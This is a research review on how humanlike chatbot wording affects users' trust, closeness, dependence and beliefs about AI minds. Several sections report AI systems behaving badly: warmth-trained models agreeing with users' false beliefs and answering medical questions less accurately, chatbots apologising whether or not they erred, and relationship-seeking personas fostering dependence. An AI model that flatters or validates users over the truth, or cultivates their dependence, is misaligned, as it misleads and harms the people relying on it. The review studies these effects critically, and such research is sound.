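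Participants' belief that the chatbot was personalised to them was partly mistaken. Among those whose chatbot had no access to their earlier conversations, people with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13.2 points more personalised than people with a relationship-avoiding version did. A friendly manner seems to have led them to credit the chatbot with knowing them, which is a form of intelligence attribution, and might also lead them to assume that its advice takes their circumstances into account when it doesn't.

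The effect on reliance was small, and it is based on participants' own reports of using the chatbot's information, acting on its advice and wanting to discuss problems with it. Topic had a larger effect. People assigned to emotional and personal conversations scored 8.6 points higher on this measure than people assigned to political ones, and the gap widened over the month. This is partly to be expected, since personal conversations produce more advice to act on than political ones. The trial didn't test whether the advice was good.

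The relationship-seeking versions' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points at the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Participants' sense of the chatbot as a friend formed within a week and then stayed about the same. Sadness at the end of conversations increased by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

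Kirk and colleagues see this as the beginning of dependence, in which people want something more while liking it less. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, based on whether each person's sadness and liking rose or fell. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because random ups and downs would produce the pattern in about a quarter of people. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. However, when participants could spend extra time at the end saying goodbye to the chatbot, the relationship-seeking versions didn't lead to more goodbyes overall.

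To test whether a month of conversations made the difference, the researchers had a separate group of 1,506 people talk to the chatbot once and return a month later. In this group, the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on belief that AI is conscious. Kirk and colleagues take this to mean that the belief needs repeated exposure, but a single conversation could have had an effect that faded during the month. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* reports that five days of friendly conversation left general attitudes to chatbots largely unchanged. This fits a slow effect, but that experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison.

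### Trust and dependence in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran another four-week trial, in which people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the full results in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. Some participants typed, some talked to a neutral voice and some to a more expressive one. The researchers also assigned participants to personal conversations, non-personal conversations or a free choice of topic. The trial measured emotional dependence, meaning distress at being without the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. After the first week it averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, so most people reported very little.

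After the researchers adjusted for how long each person used the chatbot, people in both voice groups were less dependent at the end than people who typed. If more humanlike systems caused more dependence, we might expect the expressive voice to produce the most. But the adjustment may hide part of the effect, because it removes any dependence that a voice causes by keeping people talking. People in the expressive voice group used the chatbot for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for people who typed, and heavier use went with more dependence.

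In some ways, text was also the more humanlike option. The typed version kept ChatGPT's default personality and produced more empathetic replies and more self-disclosure than either voice. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether a voice makes the same words more likely to create dependence.

The study did find that people who trusted the chatbot more, or who thought it shared their emotions, were also more dependent on it. But the researchers measured trust, perceived emotion and dependence at the end and didn't manipulate any of them, so we can't tell which came first. Dependence could have come first, since someone who has come to need a chatbot has a motive to think well of it.

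Self-selection affects this trial too. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished the study. Those who dropped out may have found daily conversations with a chatbot unrewarding, in which case the results describe people who found them more rewarding than average. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so any overall change in loneliness over the month could have had other causes, such as the season.

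### A companion chatbot compared with word games

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a control group. They assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or reported effects on relationships.

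Within the Replika group, people who began with a stronger wish for company anthropomorphized the chatbot more (a correlation of 0.40), while loneliness had almost no correlation with anthropomorphism (0.03). This supports the part of the three-factor theory that concerns wanting company, but suggests that being lonely is different from wanting to talk to someone. Some lonely people may avoid company because they distrust others.

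People who anthropomorphized Replika more also said that it had affected their relationships with friends and family more (a correlation of 0.52), usually for the better. Guingrich and Graziano argue that chatbots affect human relationships through anthropomorphism. But people who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games also reported more effects on their relationships (0.33). A game like Wordle is unlikely to improve friendships by seeming human, so part of the correlation may come from people who give high ratings to everything. Anthropomorphism was not linked to scores on a separate questionnaire about social health.

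The trial gives no sign that the companion was unusually habit-forming. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after it ended, 22% of the Replika group had used the chatbot again, while 62% of the word-game group had gone back to the games. However, the researchers assigned people to Replika, and people who choose a companion themselves may respond differently.

Earlier trials that Guingrich and Graziano summarise had equally mixed results. In one, 118 people used an older chatbot, Mitsuku, for three weeks, and they felt less drawn to it and confided in it less as time went on. In a five-week study of 149 people, those encouraged to have emotional conversations with a modern chatbot became more attached to it but not more dependent on it.

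### Chat logs and the people who share them

Logs of real conversations avoid the artificial setting of a trial. Phang and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, without anyone reading them. They focused on heavy users of its voice mode. Among about 6,000 of these, most users rarely or never had conversations with signs of loneliness, dependence or affection, but a small number showed such signs in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, but a minority's rose, which an average over all users would conceal.

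The researchers also compared some users' chat logs with their survey answers. Users who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend were more likely to attribute human qualities to it in conversation and to seek its support. The comparison covered only about 400 people, all of whom had chosen to answer a pop-up survey. It also can't show whether the chatbot's manner led users to see it as a friend or whether users who wanted a friend drew out that manner.

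Researchers outside the companies that run chatbots usually depend on users to donate their logs. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026) used logs from Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. The 237 participants who donated logs exported them with a browser extension and could remove sensitive passages first. Donors were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and had lower well-being than other participants. The paper is inconsistent about how intensely donors used chatbots. Its text describes them as more intense users, but its statistical table shows that more intense users were less likely to donate.

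Self-selection can distort estimates based on donated chat logs. Suppose that 500 of a service's 10,000 users are dependent on it, and that 20% of the dependent users donate their logs but only 4% of the others do. The researchers then receive 100 logs from dependent users and 380 from the rest, so about 21% of the donors are dependent, compared with 5% of all users. If embarrassment makes dependent users less likely than others to donate, the sample understates dependence instead.

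Selection can also distort relationships between variables. If people donate either because they disclose a lot or because they are unhappy, then donors who disclose little will tend to be the unhappy ones. Confiding in a chatbot could then seem more beneficial than it is. The researchers used a statistical correction that relies on age, gender, relationship status and length of use to estimate who is likely to donate. The correction can help only to the extent that its model of why people donate is accurate.

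Recruiting from fan communities has a similar effect. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users from social media groups about companion chatbots. Those who rated the relationship more highly also showed more signs of dependence. People who join such a group probably care about their chatbot more than most users do. By contrast, Kirk and colleagues recruited their British participants to match the census, and found that 33% had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

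Much of the research on dependence has weaknesses of this kind. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical studies of reliance, attachment and dependence and judged that 16 provided weaker evidence and six provided moderate evidence. Yan chose and graded the studies alone and didn't keep complete search records, so another reviewer might have graded them differently. Yan also points out that researchers use "trust", "attachment" and "dependence" for different processes. For example, a person can be strongly attached to a chatbot without trusting its medical advice.

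Logs are an especially uncertain guide to what users believe about a chatbot's mind. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions* (2026) cites a study in which 92.9% of participants showed companion-like behaviour in their logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. People may well underestimate their own attachment, but the wording of the survey question can also produce a gap like this. For instance, the Character.AI researchers asked users to choose a single main purpose, so someone who came for entertainment and also confided in a character would count only under entertainment. Many of the donated conversations were also role-play. In one, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl discussing their feelings. A classifier could label that conversation as affectionate even if the user didn't believe the chatbot felt anything.

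## Experiments on self-disclosure, apology and warmth

A chatbot that writes "I've felt overwhelmed before exams too" seems to confide in the user, and one that writes "I'm sorry, that was my fault" seems to accept blame. People often gain each other's trust by saying such things. Researchers have tested whether chatbots do too, but most measured how close people felt to the chatbot rather than whether they believed it.

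### Why people trust those who confide and confess

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, compares a person to an onion. The outer layers hold plain facts, such as where someone works. Opinions lie further in, and the core holds the deepest feelings, especially fears and hurts. Two people become closer by taking turns disclosing things of similar depth. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, closeness also grows when the listener's response makes the speaker feel understood, validated and cared for.

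Confiding is also risky. A woman who tells a colleague about her panic attacks gives him something to gossip about. Taking that risk suggests that she trusts him, which gives him some reason to trust her in return.

People also give more weight to statements that seem to go against the speaker's interests. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) found that a convicted criminal was more persuasive when he argued for stronger courts than for weaker ones. Apologies seem to work in a similar way. *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) found that people judged an apology more sincere if the person apologizing had sacrificed something to make it.

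Jurors find it very hard to disregard a confession. Stetson University (2023) describes an experiment by the psychologist Saul Kassin in which 79% of mock jurors voted guilty when the judge admitted a confession. When the judge excluded it as unreliable and barely audible, 24% voted guilty. But when the judge excluded it because it had been obtained illegally, 65% still voted guilty. The jurors seem to have set the confession aside only when they had a reason to doubt what it said.

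However, Kassin et al. (2025) review evidence that police questioning can lead innocent people to confess, and that a false confession makes a conviction more likely and can corrupt the other evidence. People are also not good at spotting false confessions. In 2005, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick had students and police investigators judge confessions by ten prison inmates, half of whom had made theirs up for the study. The investigators were more confident than the students but generally less accurate. The public may be growing more sceptical. Palo Alto University's *When innocent confess* cites recent experiments in which potential jurors seemed to know more about false confessions than people used to.

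### When admitting fault costs nothing

An admission is evidence of a mistake only if it is more likely after a mistake than without one. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that an employee did or didn't delete a file. If 30% of guilty employees would admit to it but only 1% of innocent ones would, an employee who admits to it is 30 times as likely to be guilty as innocent, or about 97% likely to be guilty. Innocent employees rarely confess because they could lose their jobs.

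Suppose a chatbot, which has no job to lose, apologises 95% of the time when a user correctly points out a mistake and 90% of the time when the user is wrong. If the user is equally likely to be right or wrong, an apology raises the probability that the chatbot made a mistake from 50% to only 51%, even though its wording could be identical to the employee's.

These figures are invented, though ChatGPT does apologise more often than OpenAI intended. An admission may embarrass the company, but nobody there considered that risk before the text appeared on the user's screen.

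Developers could make admissions more informative by training a model to admit only mistakes it has made. Readers could then judge an admission by how accurate the model's past admissions were, as with "I'm not sure". A candid tone would add no further evidence, whether in an everyday apology or in widely reported ones such as those from xAI's chatbot Grok and Replit's coding agent.

### Making friends with a language model

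Self-disclosure by a language model can affect the reader even when the model risks nothing by it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two randomised studies with a total of 492 students recruited through German universities. They used a 15-minute text version of the Fast Friends Procedure, an exercise in which two strangers answer the same personal questions. After three introductory questions, participants answered eight more and read their partner's answer to each. Some participants had small-talk questions, while others had "deep talk" questions on subjects such as their most treasured memory and what they value most in a friendship.

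Some participants read answers that six young people had written earlier in a laboratory, and others read answers that Google's PaLM 2 model had written in advance for six invented students. The researchers added pauses to make the exchange seem live, but the answers could not respond to anything the participant had written. Any closeness therefore arose without the understanding reply that is supposed to matter so much between people.

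Participants then rated how close they felt to their partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with increasing overlap. In the first study, all 322 participants believed their partner was human.

| Type of question | Average closeness, human-written answers | Average closeness, AI-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Deep talk | 3.85 | 4.48 |

Kleinert and colleagues found that AI-written answers produced more closeness than human answers in deep talk (p = 0.028). In small talk, the human answers produced slightly more closeness, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.091). The researchers had predicted that people would feel closer to the human partners, especially in deep talk.

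The researchers think the model did better in deep talk because it disclosed more. They measured self-disclosure with software that counts words about the self, emotions and social life. The AI's deep-talk answers scored 38.0 and the human ones 32.3, and participants felt closer to partners with higher scores (a correlation of 0.24). This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment didn't vary self-disclosure separately from the answers' other qualities. There were also only 12 deep-talk partners, and the AI's answers may have been more vivid or better written. The software also can't distinguish real disclosures from invented ones, and the six students the AI played had no real memories to disclose.

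Kleinert and colleagues suggest that the model disclosed more because it faced no risk. People often hold back from confiding in a stranger, who might be indifferent or misuse the information. The model's candour may have made readers feel closer to it when they thought its answers came from a person.

The second study tested the effect of believing that a partner is an AI. It combined the 164 people from the first study who had deep-talk questions with 170 new participants, who believed they were talking to an AI. About half of the new participants actually read the human-written answers. Closeness averaged 3.72 with the AI label and 4.17 with the human label (p = 0.028). Closeness still rose by about 1.0 points during the eight questions for people who thought their partner was an AI, compared with about 1.2 for people who thought it was human. Those who thought it was an AI also wrote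 shorter answers, averaging 182 words instead of 198, though their answers were just as personal according to the software.

The paper's full title adds that the AI did better "only when labelled as human". The averages fit that claim, since a rough calculation from the published figures puts closeness at about 3.7 for both human-written and AI-written answers under the AI label. But the study's direct test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.155), so the claim that the AI did better only under the human label needs more evidence.

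The researchers had also planned to measure trust with a version of the trust game, but nearly half of the participants sent the maximum amount. This left too little variation to compare the groups, so they dropped the measure, and their results cover only closeness.

### Chatbots that talk about their own feelings

Experiments on chatbots' self-disclosure measure outcomes that are easy to confuse: how close users feel to the chatbot, how much they tell it, how much they like it, and whether they believe its factual claims.

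In an often-cited experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018), participants disclosed either facts or feelings to a partner they believed was a chatbot or a person, although a person wrote the replies in both cases. *Replika in the Metaverse* reports that the 98 participants benefited as much from confiding in the supposed chatbot as in the supposed person. This is good evidence that people can find it helpful to confide in something they think is a machine, but not that they respond to a machine's disclosures, because the experiment didn't vary what the chatbot disclosed.

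In *"I Hear You, I Feel You"* (Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, 2020), 47 people talked for three weeks to a chatbot that disclosed a lot about itself, a little or nothing. People whose chatbot disclosed the most also disclosed more deeply themselves, and came to feel closer to it and enjoy it more. Park, Park and Seo's more recent *Self-Disclosing Chatbot* uses the same effect to help students talk about stress. The chatbot mentions its own worries before asking about theirs. Estimates of stress from these conversations came within one point of a standard questionnaire score 94% of the time, compared with 86% for a chatbot that asked the same questions but disclosed nothing.

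Liang, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Dialoging Resonance*, compared different depths of chatbot self-disclosure. They had 372 people discuss films and the COVID-19 pandemic with a chatbot, which ended the film conversation by recommending a film and the pandemic conversation by recommending something like a walk or a break from technology. One version shared only facts about itself, such as having watched *Titanic*. A second also gave opinions, a third added feelings, and a fourth matched the depth of the user's own disclosures.

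Users tended to reciprocate the chatbot's disclosures. When it expressed a feeling about the pandemic, their replies averaged 12.4 words, compared with 9.7 after it stated a fact. They also found the chatbot that shared feelings warmer than the one that shared only facts, and in conversations about films, they also felt closer to it. At least one participant questioned the chatbot's disclosures, replying "I didn't know chatbots had a house!" when it said it had been stuck at its house for a week.

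Counselling chatbots have produced similar results for liking. *Effect of AI chatbot emotional disclosure on user satisfaction and reuse intention* (2023) assigned 348 American adults to a counselling session with a chatbot that disclosed either only facts or humanlike emotions. People whose chatbot disclosed emotions were more satisfied and more inclined to use it again. A statistical analysis linked these differences to feeling closer to the chatbot and being more willing to share emotions with it. But people can be satisfied with a session even if the advice was poor.

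A chatbot's emotional disclosure can also make people less willing to disclose. In Shan's *Designing Mental Health Chatbots* (2025), a bachelor's thesis, 94 people played the part of a stressed student. Their willingness to disclose changed for the worse with a chatbot that claimed to have felt overwhelmed too, compared with chatbots that disclosed facts or nothing. The role-play may explain this result, since participants had no troubles of their own to share. The thesis also describes its design inconsistently. According to the abstract, every participant used all three chatbots, but according to the methods section, each used only one.

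The chatbot's appearance may also matter. In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), 193 Korean students had a scripted session with an AI counsellor called Cure, shown as either a photograph of a woman or a picture of a faceless robot. Cure gave advice without disclosing anything, described a painful experience that someone else had told it about, or described the same experience as its own. A separate group of 41 people read all three versions and rated Cure's capacity to feel at 3.2 with no disclosure, 3.8 with the second-hand story and 4.3 with the first-person story. First-person stories about pain can thus lead readers to attribute a capacity to feel to a chatbot even when they know it is an AI.

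Disclosure also made the students feel closer to Cure, but it had no overall effect on trust, which the researchers measured by asking how competent Cure seemed as a counsellor. With the woman's photograph, ratings generally rose as Cure disclosed more. With the robot picture, closeness was highest when Cure retold someone else's experience, and trust showed a similar pattern. That peak needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the researchers removed 21 people from that group whose responses looked suspicious, leaving 31.

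### Whether disclosure makes claims more believable

None of these experiments gave people a mixture of true and false claims and recorded which ones they believed. Kim and colleagues did this with doubt expressed in the first person, and Yazan and colleagues did it with a warm style, but neither isolated the effect of personal disclosure.

Liang and colleagues came closest because they asked about the chatbot's recommendations. Participants whose chatbot shared feelings thought it more useful, wise and beneficial to follow its recommendation than those whose chatbot shared only opinions, but they weren't significantly more inclined to follow it. In the abstract, they report "a higher tendency to accept the recommendation", which fits the participants' attitudes better than their intentions.

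Even the effect on attitudes is uncertain. The analysis seems to treat each participant's two conversations as if they came from different people, because its test has 350 degrees of freedom although the two groups contained only 176 people. Someone who liked one recommendation was probably more likely to like the other, so the p-value overstates the evidence. The chatbot that shared feelings also wrote longer messages, which may have contributed to the effect. Whether to take a walk has no factually correct answer, so a better attitude to that suggestion wasn't a mistake.

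Shan asked participants whether they trusted the information that chatbots provide, among other questions, and found no significant effect of disclosure on trust. *I'm Hurt Too* reports that disclosure did influence trust, by making a chatbot seem more empathetic and better at solving problems. That conclusion comes from interviews with 21 people in three groups, which can suggest why someone might trust a chatbot but can't show how often disclosure has this effect.

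### Apologies after mistakes

Apologies can restore trust in some circumstances. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, ran a simulated office evacuation with 319 people. A robot first guided them badly, then asked them to follow it in an emergency. An apology made people more willing to follow if it came with the new request, but not if it came straight after the mistake, even though the timing had no bearing on whether the robot now knew the way out.

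The best wording for an apology may depend on how human the system seems. In *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?* (2021), Kim and Song had people make 40 investment choices with an AI adviser that damaged their trust by giving some bad advice. A humanlike adviser regained more trust when it blamed itself, while a machine-like one did better when it blamed outside causes. If both advisers had made the same mistake for the same reason, the more effective apology would have been false for one of them.

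Mahmood, Fung and colleagues (2022), in *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, found that their 37 participants rated AI agents that accepted blame and apologised sincerely as more intelligent and likeable than agents that blamed others. A system can produce "that was my fault" without identifying what went wrong, so although recognising a mistake takes some ability, the apology is a poor basis for judging the system's intelligence.

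Jang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people lose less trust in humanlike agents than in other agents after mistakes. This could be useful if people would otherwise abandon a good system after one error. To find out whether an apology causes overtrust, researchers would need to have the system keep giving both right and wrong answers after the apology, and record which ones people accept.

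### The accuracy cost of training for warmth

In the experiments so far, the chatbot's wording changed while its accuracy stayed the same or didn't matter. But developers usually make a chatbot warmer through training, which can also change its answers. Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the AnthroBench study, and two colleagues examined this effect in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs.

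The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies and compared each one with its original version on questions with clear answers.

| Subject of the questions | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
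|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 percentage points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 points higher than those of the original models, which ranged from 4% to 35%. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, of 10 to 30 points. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of a myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss how it could help.

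One possible reason is that people who want to seem kind often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and a model that learns to write more like them may pick up these habits. Another reason is that people who rate replies during training may reward warmth over correctness.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. So training hadn't damaged the models generally. Warm replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. They also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

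Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth is the main cause of the accuracy losses. They assembled 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on ChatGPT's original replies. These models often lost at least as much accuracy as models trained on warm rewrites. A DeepSeek model's accuracy on trivia fell from 49% to 35% after training on the original replies, and to 44% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues argue that the losses come mostly from training a model on casual conversations and then testing it on something else.

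That is a serious objection, but it doesn't fully explain why the cold models did so well. The cold and warm models in the earlier experiment were trained on the same conversations, and GPT-4o had rewritten both sets of replies. Shi and colleagues' unchanged replies came from an older version of ChatGPT, so they may have differed from the warm ones in quality as well as tone.

Some of Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth has a drawback. They built a smaller training set that resembled the tests, and wrote one version with warm replies throughout and another with a tone suited to each subject, such as direct for mathematics and warm for emotional support. Most of the accuracy losses shrank or vanished with both versions. But on a test of whether user pressure makes a model contradict answers it otherwise gives, all three models did worse after uniformly warm training than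 after training with a varied tone. The Llama model scored 27% after the warm version and 42% after the varied one, compared with 50% originally. Warm training may therefore do little harm to a model's knowledge but make the model less likely to state that knowledge to someone who wants a different answer.

The size of the effect also depends on the model and the method. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses when they only instructed models to be warm. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) instructed 13 models to adopt agreeable personalities and found that some became much more sycophantic, while others changed little or became less so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces the pressure towards sycophancy in training to the instructions developers give the AI judges that score a model's replies. If that is right, developers could reduce that pressure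 by writing better instructions, without making the model colder.

Training a chatbot to be warmer could increase overtrust by making it less accurate while making readers trust it more. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes three experiments with 2,405 people, who trusted assistants more when the assistants validated them. In the invented example from the start of this report, friendlier wording led a reader to accept 76 right answers and 17 wrong ones, up from 72 and 14. Suppose the training that produced this wording also cut the chatbot's accuracy from 80% to 73%. If the reader still accepted 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones, she would accept 69 right answers and 23 wrong ones, which is fewer right and more wrong than with the original wording, even though she trusted the chatbot more.

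None of these experiments measured both halves of that calculation. Ibrahim and colleagues tested models without readers, and the experiments with readers kept the chatbot's accuracy fixed. Commercial chatbots also go through more elaborate training, and people may seldom combine a sad remark with a factual question. When they do, someone asking about a parent's heart attack may be especially grateful for a kind reply and too frightened to check it.

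## Beliefs about a chatbot's mind and their link to trust

If humanlike text raises trust by making people see a mind in a chatbot, people who see more of a mind should also rely on it more. Most experiments on wording and warmth can't test this, because they change the text and measure trust without asking readers how much of a mind they see in the chatbot. Other researchers have surveyed what people think chatbots can know and feel, compared the answers with how often the same people follow a chatbot's advice, and tried to change these beliefs without changing the chatbot's output.

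### How many people think AI is conscious

In surveys, the share of Americans who think AI is or might be conscious has ranged from about a sixth to two-thirds. Differences in the questions probably explain most of that range.

In July 2023, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for consciousness from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). A third chose 1. University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* (2024) says the other two-thirds think ChatGPT has some degree of consciousness, and quotes Colombatto as saying that for most of the public, AI consciousness "is already a reality". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* goes further, saying that most people believe language models have conscious experiences just like humans do.

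The ratings don't support either statement. The two-thirds includes people who chose 5 out of 100, which is close to answering no. When Colombatto used the same scale with 410 people a year later, 57% chose a number above 1, but half of all participants chose 6 or lower. The scale also can't distinguish someone who thinks ChatGPT is probably not conscious from someone who is sure it is slightly conscious.

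Sentience Institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) reports nationally representative surveys from five years between 2021 and 2026. About 17% of Americans now think some current AIs are sentient.

| What counted as a yes | Earlier survey | Later survey |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking that some current AIs are sentient | 18% (2021) | 17% (2026) |
| Rating ChatGPT's consciousness above 1 out of 100 | 67% (2023) | 57% (2024) |

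We can compare the figures within each row but not between rows. No survey found that belief rose from 18% to 67% in two years and then fell sharply, though someone reading down the table could conclude that.

The surveys show no sign of growing belief. The average rating of ChatGPT's consciousness fell from 25.6 in 2023 to 21.5 in 2024, though Colombatto suspects that the samples differed and that people hadn't changed their minds. The 2024 participants also took a quiz with ChatGPT's supposed help, but this doesn't explain the fall, because those who gave their ratings before the quiz averaged only 18.7. The Sentience Institute's series is better evidence about the trend because it covers five years. The share of people who saw AI as having emotions and feelings was higher in 2023 than in 2021, but had returned to its 2021 level by 2026.

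Meanwhile, more people have started using chatbots. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center finding that 49% of American adults use them, up from 33% two years earlier. This complicates Colombatto and Fleming's finding that people who used ChatGPT more also considered it more conscious. If use produced the belief, we would expect the belief to have spread as use grew. Perhaps people inclined to see a mind in ChatGPT use it more. What people use chatbots for may matter too. According to Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten adults use them to search for information, one of the most common uses, and 38% of employed adults use them for tasks at work. A quarter or fewer use them for fun. In Colombatto's 2024 survey, consciousness ratings rose with use of social AI such as Replika but had no detectable link with use of chatbots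 such as ChatGPT.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities. They considered ChatGPT about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock, and placed the AI systems as a whole between inanimate objects and ants for agency, such as planning and acting. But the 529 people Stone surveyed for *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (2025) rated ChatGPT above infants and animals for thinking, and below everything except robots for experience. These results needn't conflict, because it is easier to credit a chatbot with thinking than with acting. In the ten-country experiment, by contrast, 75% of people rated a chatbot as conscious just after a friendly chat with it.

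In all of these surveys that ask about both kinds of capacity, people credit chatbots with more intelligence than feeling.

### Taking ChatGPT's advice about populations

*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) compared such beliefs with people's behavior. This was the 2024 study with the quiz. The researchers recruited 500 Americans, with a mix of ages and genders similar to the country's, and kept 410 after exclusions.

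Each participant answered 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After each answer, they saw ChatGPT's choice and could keep their answer or switch. In a separate part of the study, participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness and then 20 other mental states and capacities, again from 1 to 100. Ten of these concerned intelligence, including memory, planning and reasoning, and ten concerned experience, including guilt, hope and pleasure. About half of the participants did the ratings before the questions.

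The advice came from the answers of people who had taken the quiz earlier, not from ChatGPT. This let the researchers control how accurate the advice was and how it looked. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as participants' own first answers (62.7%).

Participants disagreed with the advice on 39% of the questions, or about 15 each, and switched on 58% of those. Their final answers were right 63.1% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. Each question had only two possible answers, so one side was right in every disagreement. Since participants and their hidden advisers were equally good at the quiz, each was right in about half of the disagreements, and switching was about as likely to make an answer wrong as to correct it.

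Participants had some reason to follow the advice, since they thought it came from ChatGPT, and the real ChatGPT would very likely have known more populations than they did. But they seem to have responded to the name rather than the quality of the advice. People who happened to get more accurate advice were not detectably more willing to take it, and participants switched at least as often in the last 20 questions (60%) as in the first 20 (57%). They had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was, because the researchers only occasionally asked them which country ChatGPT had just chosen and told them whether they had remembered correctly.

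The researchers excluded 82 people who got too many of these memory questions wrong. That is a sensible check on attention, but it may also have removed some people who ignored the advice. If so, 58% is a little high.

### Intelligence predicts reliance and feeling does not

On average, participants rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Colombatto and colleagues compared these ratings with how often each person switched.

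People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched more often. This link is modest, but the evidence for it is strong. Two participants' ratings of ChatGPT's intelligence typically differed by 25 points. In the published model, a participant whose rating was that much higher switched about 8 percentage points more often, or roughly once more over 15 disagreements.

People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT switched less often. This link was weaker, and its size is hard to state because in the model it can vary with how intelligent the person considers ChatGPT. The researchers suggest that people may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased, and so as a worse source of facts.

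Consciousness ratings had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10). The researchers assessed it with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data were about twice as likely if there was no correlation as if there was one in either direction, but about 50 times as likely if there was no correlation as if there was a positive one. So the study leaves open whether people who think ChatGPT is conscious follow its advice slightly less, but it is strong evidence that they don't follow it more. Colombatto and colleagues point out that consciousness ratings rose with both experience and intelligence ratings, which had opposite links with switching that may have partly cancelled out.

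However, participants who gave ChatGPT higher consciousness ratings also said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25). The correlation with how much they said they trusted its advice on the quiz was only 0.11, and the Bayesian test was inconclusive.

People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the quiz did switch more (a correlation of 0.58), and so did people who said they trusted it in general (0.41). Evidently, part of stated trust guides behaviour and part doesn't, and consciousness ratings seem to go with the second part. Some of the link between consciousness ratings and stated trust may come from how people use rating scales. Someone who moves every slider to the right will rate ChatGPT as both conscious and trustworthy, but that habit wouldn't affect a choice between Colombia and Germany. The words "in general" may also have brought other uses to mind, such as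 advice about a quarrel, where an ability to feel might seem more useful than it does for questions about populations.

These results indicate that, at least for factual questions, trust depends on which mental capacities people see in a chatbot, not just on whether they see a mind. If "I was worried" leads readers to credit a chatbot with feelings, this study gives no reason to expect that they will accept more of its facts. Phrases like "I remember" or "I worked it out" are more concerning because they suggest the capacities that went with switching. In the student experiment by Kadambi and colleagues, too, a more competent chatbot gained much more trust, while one that shared the user's feelings gained no clear increase. Liao and Sundar's health assistant is a partial counterexample because it gained trust by seeming less mechanical, without seeming more accurate. However, that study concerned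 illness and measured belief by asking participants.

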